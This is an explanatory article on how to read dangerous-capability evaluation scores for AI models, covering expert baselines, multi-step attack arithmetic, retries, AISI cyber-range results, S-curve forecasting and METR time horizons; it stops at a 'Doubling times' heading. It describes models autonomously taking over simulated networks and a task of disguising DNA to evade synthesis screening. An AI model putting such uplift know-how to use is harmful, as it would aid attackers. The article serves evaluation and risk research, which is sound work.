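# Reporting partial progress toward dangerous AI capability thresholds

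## What does "40% of expert performance" measure?

AI companies and government bodies test advanced models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many of the results they publish fall short of the level at which a developer has promised to act, and these results often use a percentage to compare the model with human experts. A phrase like "40% of expert performance" has at least five meanings, which can place a model anywhere from barely above chance to nearly level with a typical specialist.

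### Tests, thresholds and baselines

A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. It may use multiple-choice questions on laboratory technique, long tasks at a computer, or a trial in which people attempt a task with and without the model. Developers publish the results in a *model report*, which many of them call a system card or model card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, says that companies cite these results to support important claims about how risky a model is.

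A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said it will require stronger safeguards or other action. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, says a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. Neither condition includes a test score. The threshold describes what the model, or a person using it, could do in the real world, while a score measures how many items on a particular test the model got right with particular prompts and tools.

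A developer needs an argument to connect a score to a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice from an industry body of AI developers, describes three common kinds. A developer can compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it is probably safe too. A developer can also test for a bottleneck. If specialists think that novices cannot make a weapon because they lack laboratory skill, and the model cannot supply that skill, the obstacle remains. Or a developer can simulate the threat by having novices work through a stand-in for the dangerous sequence of steps, some with the model and some without. In each case the test result is only one premise, so a perfectly measured score still leads to the wrong conclusion if, for example, the specialists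 were mistaken about the bottleneck.

OpenAI's decisions illustrate the difference between a test score and the judgment it informs. In its April 2026 model report for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it tested the model against a set of widely used, hardened software projects. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity against their standard configurations, and OpenAI placed it below Critical. For a later model, Astra, test results and expert assessments together led OpenAI to announce in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. That statement expressed uncertainty about the model's capability level, even though the test scores were known. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then declared the threshold met and listed the protections that followed, including stricter isolation and encryption of the stored model.

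Steph Batalis, a biochemist who writes on AI and biology, wants readers to keep the two apart, as scientists do with laboratory results. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol. That is not direct evidence that the model can help a user whose experiment has failed, though the two abilities may overlap. ProtocolQA, one of the tests in the GPT-5.5 report, consists of 108 questions made by planting errors in published protocols.

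The last term is the *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same test. McCaslin and colleagues point out that if a model gets 60% on a benchmark, it is not clear what this means for real-world risk. Experts' scores give readers something to compare the 60% with, but they only show how the model compares with experts on that test.

### Five things that "40%" can mean

Suppose a news story gives a model "40% of expert performance". Any of these results could lie behind it:

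- *Item score.* The model answered 40 of 100 questions correctly.
- *Score ratio.* Experts averaged 70 points out of 100 and the model got 28.
- *Rank.* Twenty experts took the test and the model outscored eight of them.
- *Win rate.* Judges compared 50 pairs of work, one by the model and one by an expert, and preferred the model's in 20.
- *Step count.* The task has ten steps and the model completed four.

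The typical expert's position differs across these scales. On a score ratio, the typical expert is at 100%. On a rank or a win rate, the typical expert is at 50%, so a model that outscores 40% of specialists is performing like a slightly below-average specialist, which is very different from scoring 40% as high as one. On an item score, the typical expert's position is whatever experts actually scored, and readers learn very little from a model's result without knowing that score.

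Score ratios and percentile ranks also differ widely in real results. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models and biologists on three practical tasks in molecular biology. On one task, designing short pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, the twelve experts who tried it averaged 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.75. As a score ratio, that is 227% of expert performance. As a rank, it is the 58th percentile, which means that about five of the twelve experts did at least as well as the model. Both figures are correct. Five people scoring 0.75 or more account for nearly all the points the twelve earned, so the other seven must have scored close to zero, and hardly anyone scored near the average of 0.33.

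Win rates can be misread in a different way. OpenAI reports that Astra beat a human baseline for economy of action on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, "effectively reaching human parity". Because the 96% is a share of levels, it means Astra did better than the baseline on almost all of them, though it doesn't show by how much. The phrase "human parity" would suit a model that achieved 96% of the human score.

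The meaning of a step count depends on which steps the model completed. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) divided a protein-design project into eight steps and scored each separately, supplying correct answers from earlier steps where the model needed them. Every model that did not refuse the work succeeded at choosing a program to check the finished designs in at least eight runs out of ten, but no model succeeded at working out a design strategy in more than three runs out of ten. A model could therefore complete 40% of the steps in such a project by doing only the ones that involve looking things up.

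Partial credit also makes the score harder to interpret. On the step that involved running a design program, Claude Sonnet 4 and the human experts both averaged 0.86, but only about half of the experts and four in ten of the model's runs got everything right.

### Correcting for guesses

Multiple-choice tests add a complication of their own, because a test-taker who knows nothing still gets some answers right. With *k* options per question, someone who knows a fraction *p* of the answers and guesses the rest at random will on average score

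*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, and therefore *p* = (*s* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

If a model scores 40% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question and experts score 70%, the raw ratio is 40/70, or 57%. But blind guessing would score 25% on average. Correcting for guessing lowers the model's score to 20% and the experts' to 60%, so the model's corrected score is a third of the experts'. Subtracting 25 points from each original score gives the same ratio, 15/45, with less arithmetic.

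The effect is largest at the bottom of the scale. A model that knows nothing scores 25% by guessing, which a careless reader could take for 36% of expert performance. A model with a score ratio of 40% scores 28%, which is three points above guessing and 7% of the way from guessing to the expert score.

The correction assumes that test-takers guess at random, but they can often rule out some of the options. Batalis asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail at the first can do the second by elimination. A test-taker who can always rule out two of four options will average 50% even if they can't produce a single answer unaided, and their corrected score will imply that they know a third of the answers. McCaslin and colleagues add that answer options can contain patterns that tip a model toward the right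 one. So the corrected figure is better than the raw one, but it can still overstate what the model knows. Questions that require a written answer mostly avoid the problem, and OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA in that form to make it harder and more realistic.

### Which experts?

Every comparison with experts has the experts' result in it, and that result is much less solid than the word "expert" suggests.

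Cai and colleagues recruited 11 researchers, all with a doctorate or at least five years of relevant experience. Seven of them also had hands-on experience with protein-design tools. With four hours to run the design program, those seven averaged 0.94, the other four averaged 0.72, and the whole group averaged 0.86. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.76 on the same task, which is 81% of expert performance if the baseline is the seven with tool experience, 88% if it is the whole group, and 106% if it is the other four. All three baselines are defensible, but the 106% could easily be noise because that group had only four people.

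The expert baseline also depends on how hard the experts tried and what tools they used. The ABC-Bench experts had doctorates in biology or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on the three tasks. Liu and colleagues paid them $200 per finished task, with a limit of five hours, on condition of "reasonable effort" and with no bonus for a good score. By comparison, the invented example of good practice in McCaslin and colleagues' standard has experts earning $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. The ABC-Bench experts also had to solve the problems by writing code, where a working biologist would more naturally use a dedicated DNA-design tool, and several made programming errors. Liu and colleagues say that this design may have held the experts back, and that there is "no consensus" on who counts as an expert. A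 baseline that is too low inflates every ratio built on it and so overstates the risk, while one drawn from a handful of elite specialists makes the same model look further behind.

Some tests are so hard that specialists do poorly even in their own field. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the nonprofit SecureBio. In the version that OpenAI uses, the median expert scores 22.1%. A model that answers 40% of those questions correctly far outscores the median expert, while a model at 40% of the expert's score answers only about 8.8% correctly. Liu and colleagues report a similar case. On their hardest task for models, disguising DNA fragments so that screening of synthesis orders would miss them, Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.39, but the experts averaged 0.22.

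The GPT-5.5 report compares models with experts on four biology tests, but the statistic it uses varies from test to test. The table uses a hypothetical model that scores 40% on all four.

| Test | Expert figure that OpenAI uses | A 40% score as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (SecureBio) | 22.1%, median expert | 181% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4%, 80th-percentile expert out of 12 | 110% |
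| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54%, consensus of experts (19 took part) | 74% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80%, consensus of experts | 50%, before any correction for guessing |

Part of the spread comes from the difficulty of the questions and part from the baseline. A consensus of experts will usually beat its average member, so a model looks weaker when measured against the consensus. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded all expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the model fell short of the expert consensus on ProtocolQA. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.5's successor outscored every human expert on each of the group's knowledge benchmarks.

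### The proportional reading

A natural reading of a 40% score, the *proportional reading*, is that the model is 40% of the way to the threshold and that the rest will come at the same pace. These two claims need separate evidence, even when the reader knows which of the five meanings applies, the score has been corrected for guessing, and the experts were well chosen and well paid.

A score that is 40% of the expert score is 40% of the way to danger only if a score of zero means no danger, the expert score is exactly at the threshold, and every point in between counts for the same amount. Developers do not generally claim any of this. OpenAI calls its 80th-percentile expert on TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold", a marker that it chose for one test. For DNA design, it set the marker at an 80% win rate over a freely available computer program, with no human expert in the comparison.

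Reading the score proportionally also implies that progress will continue at the same pace. If models took two years to go from 0% to 40%, someone reading it this way would expect them to gain 20 percentage points a year and reach 100% in another three years.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. Scores could rise from 40% by a steady 20 points a year, but if the danger begins at 45%, models would reach it in three months. Or the danger could begin at the expert score, 60 points away, and the next model could close the whole gap at once.

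## Why does risk not rise in step with the score?

Most tests grade a model on separate questions or tasks and average the results. Causing severe harm usually takes a whole project in which many things have to go right, and whoever attempts it will already have some of the necessary skills and materials but lack others. The average can therefore rise for a long time without changing what anyone can do, or barely move while the danger grows a lot.

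### Chains of steps

Take an attack with ten steps, all of which must succeed. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, regardless of how the other steps went, it completes the whole attack with probability *p*^10.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that scores 40% on the separate steps of a ten-step attack would finish about one attack in 10,000. Raising the score from 50% to 80% per step adds only 11 percentage points to the chance of finishing, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds about 55. With more steps, the steep rise in the chance of finishing comes at scores closer to 100%. To finish half its attacks, a model needs 93% per step when there are ten steps and 98% when there are 32.

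The steps of a real attack are rarely independent, which usually makes the whole attack more likely to succeed than the table suggests. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right against carelessly run networks and 61% against well-run ones, and faces the two equally often. It averages 80% per step but completes 46% of its attacks, nearly all of them against the careless networks. If the steps were independent, it would complete 11%. In the extreme case, a model that gets the first step right gets all the others right too. Then a model that scores 80% per step completes 80% of its attacks, and the score and the chance of success rise together.

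Retrying failed steps changes the result even more. If a model that succeeds at 80% of steps can tell when a step has failed and try it once more, its effective rate per step is 96%, and it finishes 66% of attacks. With a third try at each step, it finishes 92%. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading systems in February 2026 still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. A model that overcame this weakness could finish far more attacks with no change in its first-try score on single steps.

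### Retries

An attacker can also start the whole attack again. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 40% for ten attempts, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. A test of ten runs has a 60% chance of recording no successes, in which case the testers would report a success rate of zero.

Fifty attempts need not cost much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that an attempt at one of its hacking tasks cost about $10 on average, and always less than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). At that average, 50 attempts cost $500. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, has proposed reporting the *cost per success*,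 which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 an attempt, the cost per success is $200 for a model that succeeds 5% of the time and $20 for one that succeeds 50% of the time, a difference that would matter little to a criminal who expects to collect a ransom.

The 92% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but a 5% success rate may come from a model that always beats one target in 20 and never beats the rest. In that case, 50 attempts against a single chosen target still have only a 5% chance of success. An attacker who will accept any victim can instead try 50 different targets, which brings the chance of at least one success back to 92%.

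Repeated attempts also help more with some kinds of task than with others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting it among several shorter ones. Splitting helped most on medical and expert-knowledge questions. It helped least on tasks where the model's changes to its environment persist, such as breaking into a network. Some tasks need a long attempt. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

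The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. A hacker can quickly tell whether an exploit worked, but a flawed laboratory protocol can look like a good one until weeks of work have failed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports AISI's finding that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and barely helps where feedback is missing or late. A 5% success rate is therefore more worrying in hacking than in biology, although a clumsy failure in hacking may alert the defenders and end the attempts early.

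*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older example from a favourable setting. With improved tools, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark on a single attempt, and all of them with several attempts.

### Ladders and gates

Even a model that never fails supplies only part of what an attacker needs. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this using ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. A ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, access and staff. Every actor already has some of these resources,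 and AI adds some of the missing ones.

Whether a capability matters depends on what the actor still lacks. A model can explain how to enrich uranium, but it doesn't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so a better explanation doesn't help someone without a state's resources. A government with a civilian nuclear industry already has many of the other things it needs, and CSIS cites research suggesting that models could help such states with centrifuge decisions, simulation and procurement.

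Biology has a similar split. In August 2026, researchers reported using specialised models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. As CSIS points out, this took expert researchers, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so the new ability helps a well-equipped laboratory far more than a novice. Consistent with this, mid-2025 models made no significant difference in a laboratory trial to how many participants completed a multi-stage task.

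Bottlenecks also exist among the model's own skills. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* observes that there are usually several ways to carry out an attack, each requiring its own combination of capabilities. A model poses the risk once it meets all the minimum requirements of any one combination. A model that can only write convincing phishing emails is irrelevant to the risk of an autonomous attack on a large corporate network. If it also gains basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines, that risk rises sharply.

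An average score can rank models in the wrong order of risk when an attack requires several skills at once. Suppose an attack needs three skills, each at 7 out of 10 or better. A model that scores 10, 10 and 3 averages 7.7 and can't carry out the attack, while a model that scores 7 on all three averages 7.0 and can. If the first model's weakest skill improved from 3 to 7, its average would rise by only 1.3 points, but it would become able to carry out the attack. A human partner with the missing skill would also make the attack possible, without any change in the model's score.

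Barriers can also get higher. Stricter screening of DNA orders would reduce the risk from a model without changing its test results.

### Partial and full success on AISI's cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks for models to attack. They let researchers compare partial progress with full success on the same task. The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower is built around industrial control systems. Zero Energy, the hardest, imitates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

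| Range and date of report | Model | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions | Computing per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | up to 100M tokens |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 | up to 100M tokens |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 of 10 | up to 100M tokens |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | up to 100M tokens |
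| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 3 of 10 | up to 100M tokens |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | none | – |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | every completed run | median $429 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | every completed run | median 73.1M tokens, $168 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that average progress rose from half the steps for Opus 4.6 to just over two-thirds for the first Mythos model, while full completions rose from none to three in ten runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished two runs in ten, and a chart in The Decoder shows its average progress as equal to that of Mythos. A report that a model "completed 69% of the attack" would have been accurate for both Mythos and GPT-5.5, though each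 took over the network in only a minority of runs.

Some steps seem to be harder than others. If all were equally hard, and each run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46% of its runs, and one that averaged 16 would finish about 22%. All three models finished less often than that, as they would if a few late steps were harder than the rest. But three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and none in ten with a rate as high as 31%. These results are therefore not enough to rank GPT-5.5 against Mythos or to show that Opus 4.6 was unable to finish.

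The Cooling Tower range shows how a bottleneck can hide a skill. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished the range in three runs out of ten. The newer version also solved The Last Ones twice as often as the old one.

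The sharpest change came on Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. These are the skills of noticing and repairing errors that have a large effect in the ten-step calculation.

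Finishing a range still falls short of breaking into a real company. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards off and automated endpoint protection on, but with no security team to respond. It had also switched off some Windows protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower did not penalize actions that would set off alarms. But Zorz reports that AISI thinks better tools, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve on the Zero Energy results.

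### Many attackers, different barriers

The best argument for a smoother relation is that there are many possible attackers, and they need help with different steps. Suppose that 1,000 groups would commit a certain crime if they could. The group that needs the least help could do it with a model that scores 20 on some test, the group that needs the most would require one that scores 100, and the rest are spread evenly in between. Each group becomes capable at a particular score, but every extra point makes another 12 or 13 groups capable, so the total rises steadily from almost none at a score of 20 to 250 at 40 and 1,000 at 100.

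Nobody knows exactly what score a model must reach before it enables a given group to cause harm. A sensible estimate of the risk from even a single group will therefore rise gradually as scores improve, though the group's real ability may change suddenly.

This argument is strongest for crimes such as fraud and ransomware, which attract many perpetrators with very different levels of skill and where the damage from separate attacks adds up. It is weaker where attackers share a barrier. If 900 of the 1,000 groups lack the same laboratory skill, a model that supplies it gets all 900 past that barrier at once. Novices also far outnumber experts, so the number of capable groups will probably grow faster as models take over more of the work.

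A large number of potential attackers would make risk rise smoothly with the score, but this argument is weakest for the worst catastrophes, because very few people want to cause them. If only three groups in the world would release a pandemic virus given the chance, the number able to do so can only be zero, one, two or three, so risk would rise in jumps.

### Turning benchmark scores into risk estimates

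Some researchers have tried to measure the relation between score and risk by asking experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a cybercrime group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The scenario has six components: the number of such groups, their attempts per year, their chances of success at three successive stages, and the damage from each successful attack. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year.

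The study covered only one of them, the chance of developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had put this chance at 25% without AI. Murray and colleagues showed security experts five of the 40 hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had solved these five in times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI model could solve.

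The estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. They rose unevenly between these points. The experts' average was about 36% for a model that could solve a puzzle that had taken people 42 minutes, 35% for one that had taken 123 minutes and 48% for one that had taken 244. Several experts said the last two puzzles were of a different order of complexity.

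These numbers come from only five experts. Seven gave estimates for all the puzzles, but Murray and colleagues dropped two who had misread the question. The experts worked in two groups. On the 244-minute puzzle, the final estimates in one group ran from 55% to 60%, while both in the other were 33%. The more worried group reasoned that many criminals have weak technical skills, so a model this good would help them a lot. The other group thought that real malware development is much messier than a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. More precise Cybench scores would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the puzzles measure. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model.

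Because the estimates for each stage are multiplied together, modest gains on separate tests can produce a large change in risk. Raising the malware stage from 25% to 35% increases expected damage by 40% if everything else stays the same. If AI helps equally with the other two stages, expected damage rises to 2.7 times its original level, and if it also lets each group make twice as many attempts, it rises to 5.5 times that level. Disagreements between experts multiply too. The two groups of experts gave answers on the 244-minute puzzle that differ by a factor of almost 1.8, and the same disagreement at all three stages would make their totals differ by a factor of more than five.

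Two later papers extend the method to whole scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes estimating every component first without AI and then for given benchmark scores, and using simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this to cyberattacks, using scores from the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench and estimates from both people and language models. Such models help show which component affects the total most. Their totals are only as reliable as the judgement linking success on benchmark tasks to real crime, and estimates from five people are weak evidence for that link.

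### When to expect a jump, a plateau or a smooth rise

Risk is likely to jump when a long chain of steps depends on one skill that earlier models were weak at and a new model has it, especially if many attackers were waiting for that skill. Better recovery from errors is the clearest candidate because it raises success on every long task at once. It could also undermine plans for early warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single improvement could produce the abilities testers watch for and the dangerous ones at the same time.

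Risk is likely to plateau when an actor lacks something a model can't supply, such as fissile material. Scores can then keep rising without adding to the risk until the actor obtains it some other way. Scores can also level off while ability keeps growing. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved AISI's six longest stand-alone hacking tasks on every attempt, so a stronger model could not have scored higher on them.

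Risk should rise most smoothly where there are many attackers with different needs, a failed attempt does little to set an attacker back, and damage accumulates across attacks. Ordinary cybercrime comes closest to this. The risk from helping novices make a biological weapon seems more likely to stay flat and then jump, because most novices lack the same practical skills and a single success could be enough to cause severe harm.

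The same two models can show all three patterns in test results. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High, the level below Critical, before GPT-6 Astra reached Critical. Sol never fully completed Zero Energy, and Astra always did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, found a more moderate rise on its long attack scenarios, where average success went from 27% to 59%. On its tests against real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite, so on those alone Astra would have looked no more dangerous than Sol.

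## If a model scores 40% today, when will it score 90%?

On most tests, scores rise slowly near the bottom, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top, so the same improvement in a model can add one point or twenty, depending on the model's starting score. The proportional reading also assumes that a score will keep rising at its past pace, which is usually false. To predict when a model will score 90%, a forecaster needs to know the shape of this curve for that test and how fast models are moving along it.

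### Why scores follow an S-curve

If models improve steadily, their scores on most tests follow an S-shaped curve over time, because most tests contain a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between. Scores rise slowly while models can do only the easy tasks, quickly as they reach the middling ones, and slowly again when only the hard ones are left.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this as

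score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *α* is a slope that depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If the tasks are all about equally hard, *α* is large, and a small gain in capability takes the score from near 0% to near 100%. If they range from trivial to nearly impossible, the climb is slow. Ho and colleagues chose the formula for its simplicity, but benchmark scores do roughly follow such curves, both over time and as developers use more computing power for training. Real curves can start above 0% because of lucky guesses and level off below 100% because of mistakes in the test.

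Converting scores to the logarithm of their odds (the *log-odds*) turns the curve into a straight line. A score of 20% means one success for every four failures, or odds of 0.25. Under the formula, a steady rise in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor every month, so the log-odds rise by the same amount every month.

Suppose the best score on a test rises from 2% to 5% in six months. If it keeps rising by half a point a month, it will reach 50% in another 90 months. But the odds of success have risen from 1 to 49 to 1 to 19, a factor of almost 2.6. If they keep multiplying by 2.6 every six months, the score will reach 50% in about 19 months.

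| Months after the 5% result | Straight line | Steady log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 8% | 12% |
| 12 | 11% | 26% |
| 18 | 14% | 47% |
| 24 | 17% | 70% |
| 30 | 20% | 86% |
| 36 | 23% | 94% |

On the log-odds path, going from 40% to 90% takes between 16 and 17 months. Extending the original pace of half a point a month would give 100 months. A forecaster who instead extended the pace at 40% would expect 90% after 13 months, which is too early. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 15 months, nearly as long as going from 40% to 90%.

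Forecasts from low scores are unreliable because a few questions can change the result a lot. If the test has 100 questions, the model went from two right answers to five. If it had got four, the log-odds line would reach 50% after 27 months, and if it had got six, after 14. The line is also only a default. If a cluster of tasks all need one skill the model lacks, scores will stall and then jump, as they did on AISI's cyber ranges.

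### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that many abilities could not be predicted by extending the results of smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and they collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, almost always failed at three-digit addition, but success rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If dangerous abilities appeared the same way, tests on current models would give no warning that later models would have them.

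In their 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. If a test gives credit for a sum only when every digit is right, steady improvement in per-digit accuracy looks like a sudden jump. The completion rate of a ten-step attack shoots up late for the same reason. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gave partial credit, the improvement appeared gradual. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities had appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other counted only the top-ranked option in multiple choice. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

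This settled more about scoring than about danger. Real attacks are usually all-or-nothing too, so a jump in completed attacks matters even if the separate steps improve smoothly. Testers can use partial credit to detect progress while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero.

Later attempts to predict scores have had mixed results. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI says it predicted the model's success rate on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Multiple-choice scores have been harder to predict. Schaeffer and other colleagues argued in 2024 that a model's answer depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one, and that the wrong options' share does not change smoothly with scale. David Owen, whom Ho and colleagues cite, found in the same year that scores are especially hard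 to forecast before they reach the steep part of the S, and many dangerous capability evaluations begin in that early range. Ho and colleagues think their own method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for the same reason, since hardly any model has yet done well on them. Even when every model scores close to zero on a test, models may be closer to high scores than they appear.

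### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a measure that has no maximum score. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

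1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. They range from picking out a shell script in a list of four files (3 seconds) to fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips (8 hours).
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no usable human time, it relies on an estimate.
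3. The model attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Partial progress usually counts as failure.
4. METR fits an S-curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length in place of the model's capability. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* and *β* are numbers that the fit chooses for each model.
5. The 50% time horizon is *h*, the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.
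6. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two horizons imply that *β* is close to 1, so the odds of success are roughly *h* divided by *t*. That makes the odds about 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task.

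By the same arithmetic, going from 40% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 13.5. With *β* at 1, the time horizon has to grow by the same factor, which takes 3.75 doublings. That is 26 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or between 13 and 14 months if it doubles every 3.6 months. A shallower curve lengthens the wait. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically about five times shorter than 50% horizons, and with that gap, going from 40% to 90% takes 4.4 doublings.

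A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The same time-horizon curve can result if a model slips at random more often as tasks get longer, or if more of the long tasks require a skill it lacks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical paper that reanalyses METR's data, argues that repeated runs can identify the rate at which models fail within a task, but time-horizon curves can't. The cause of failure matters when assessing an attacker's chances, because retries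 help with random slips but not with a missing skill.

### Doubling times

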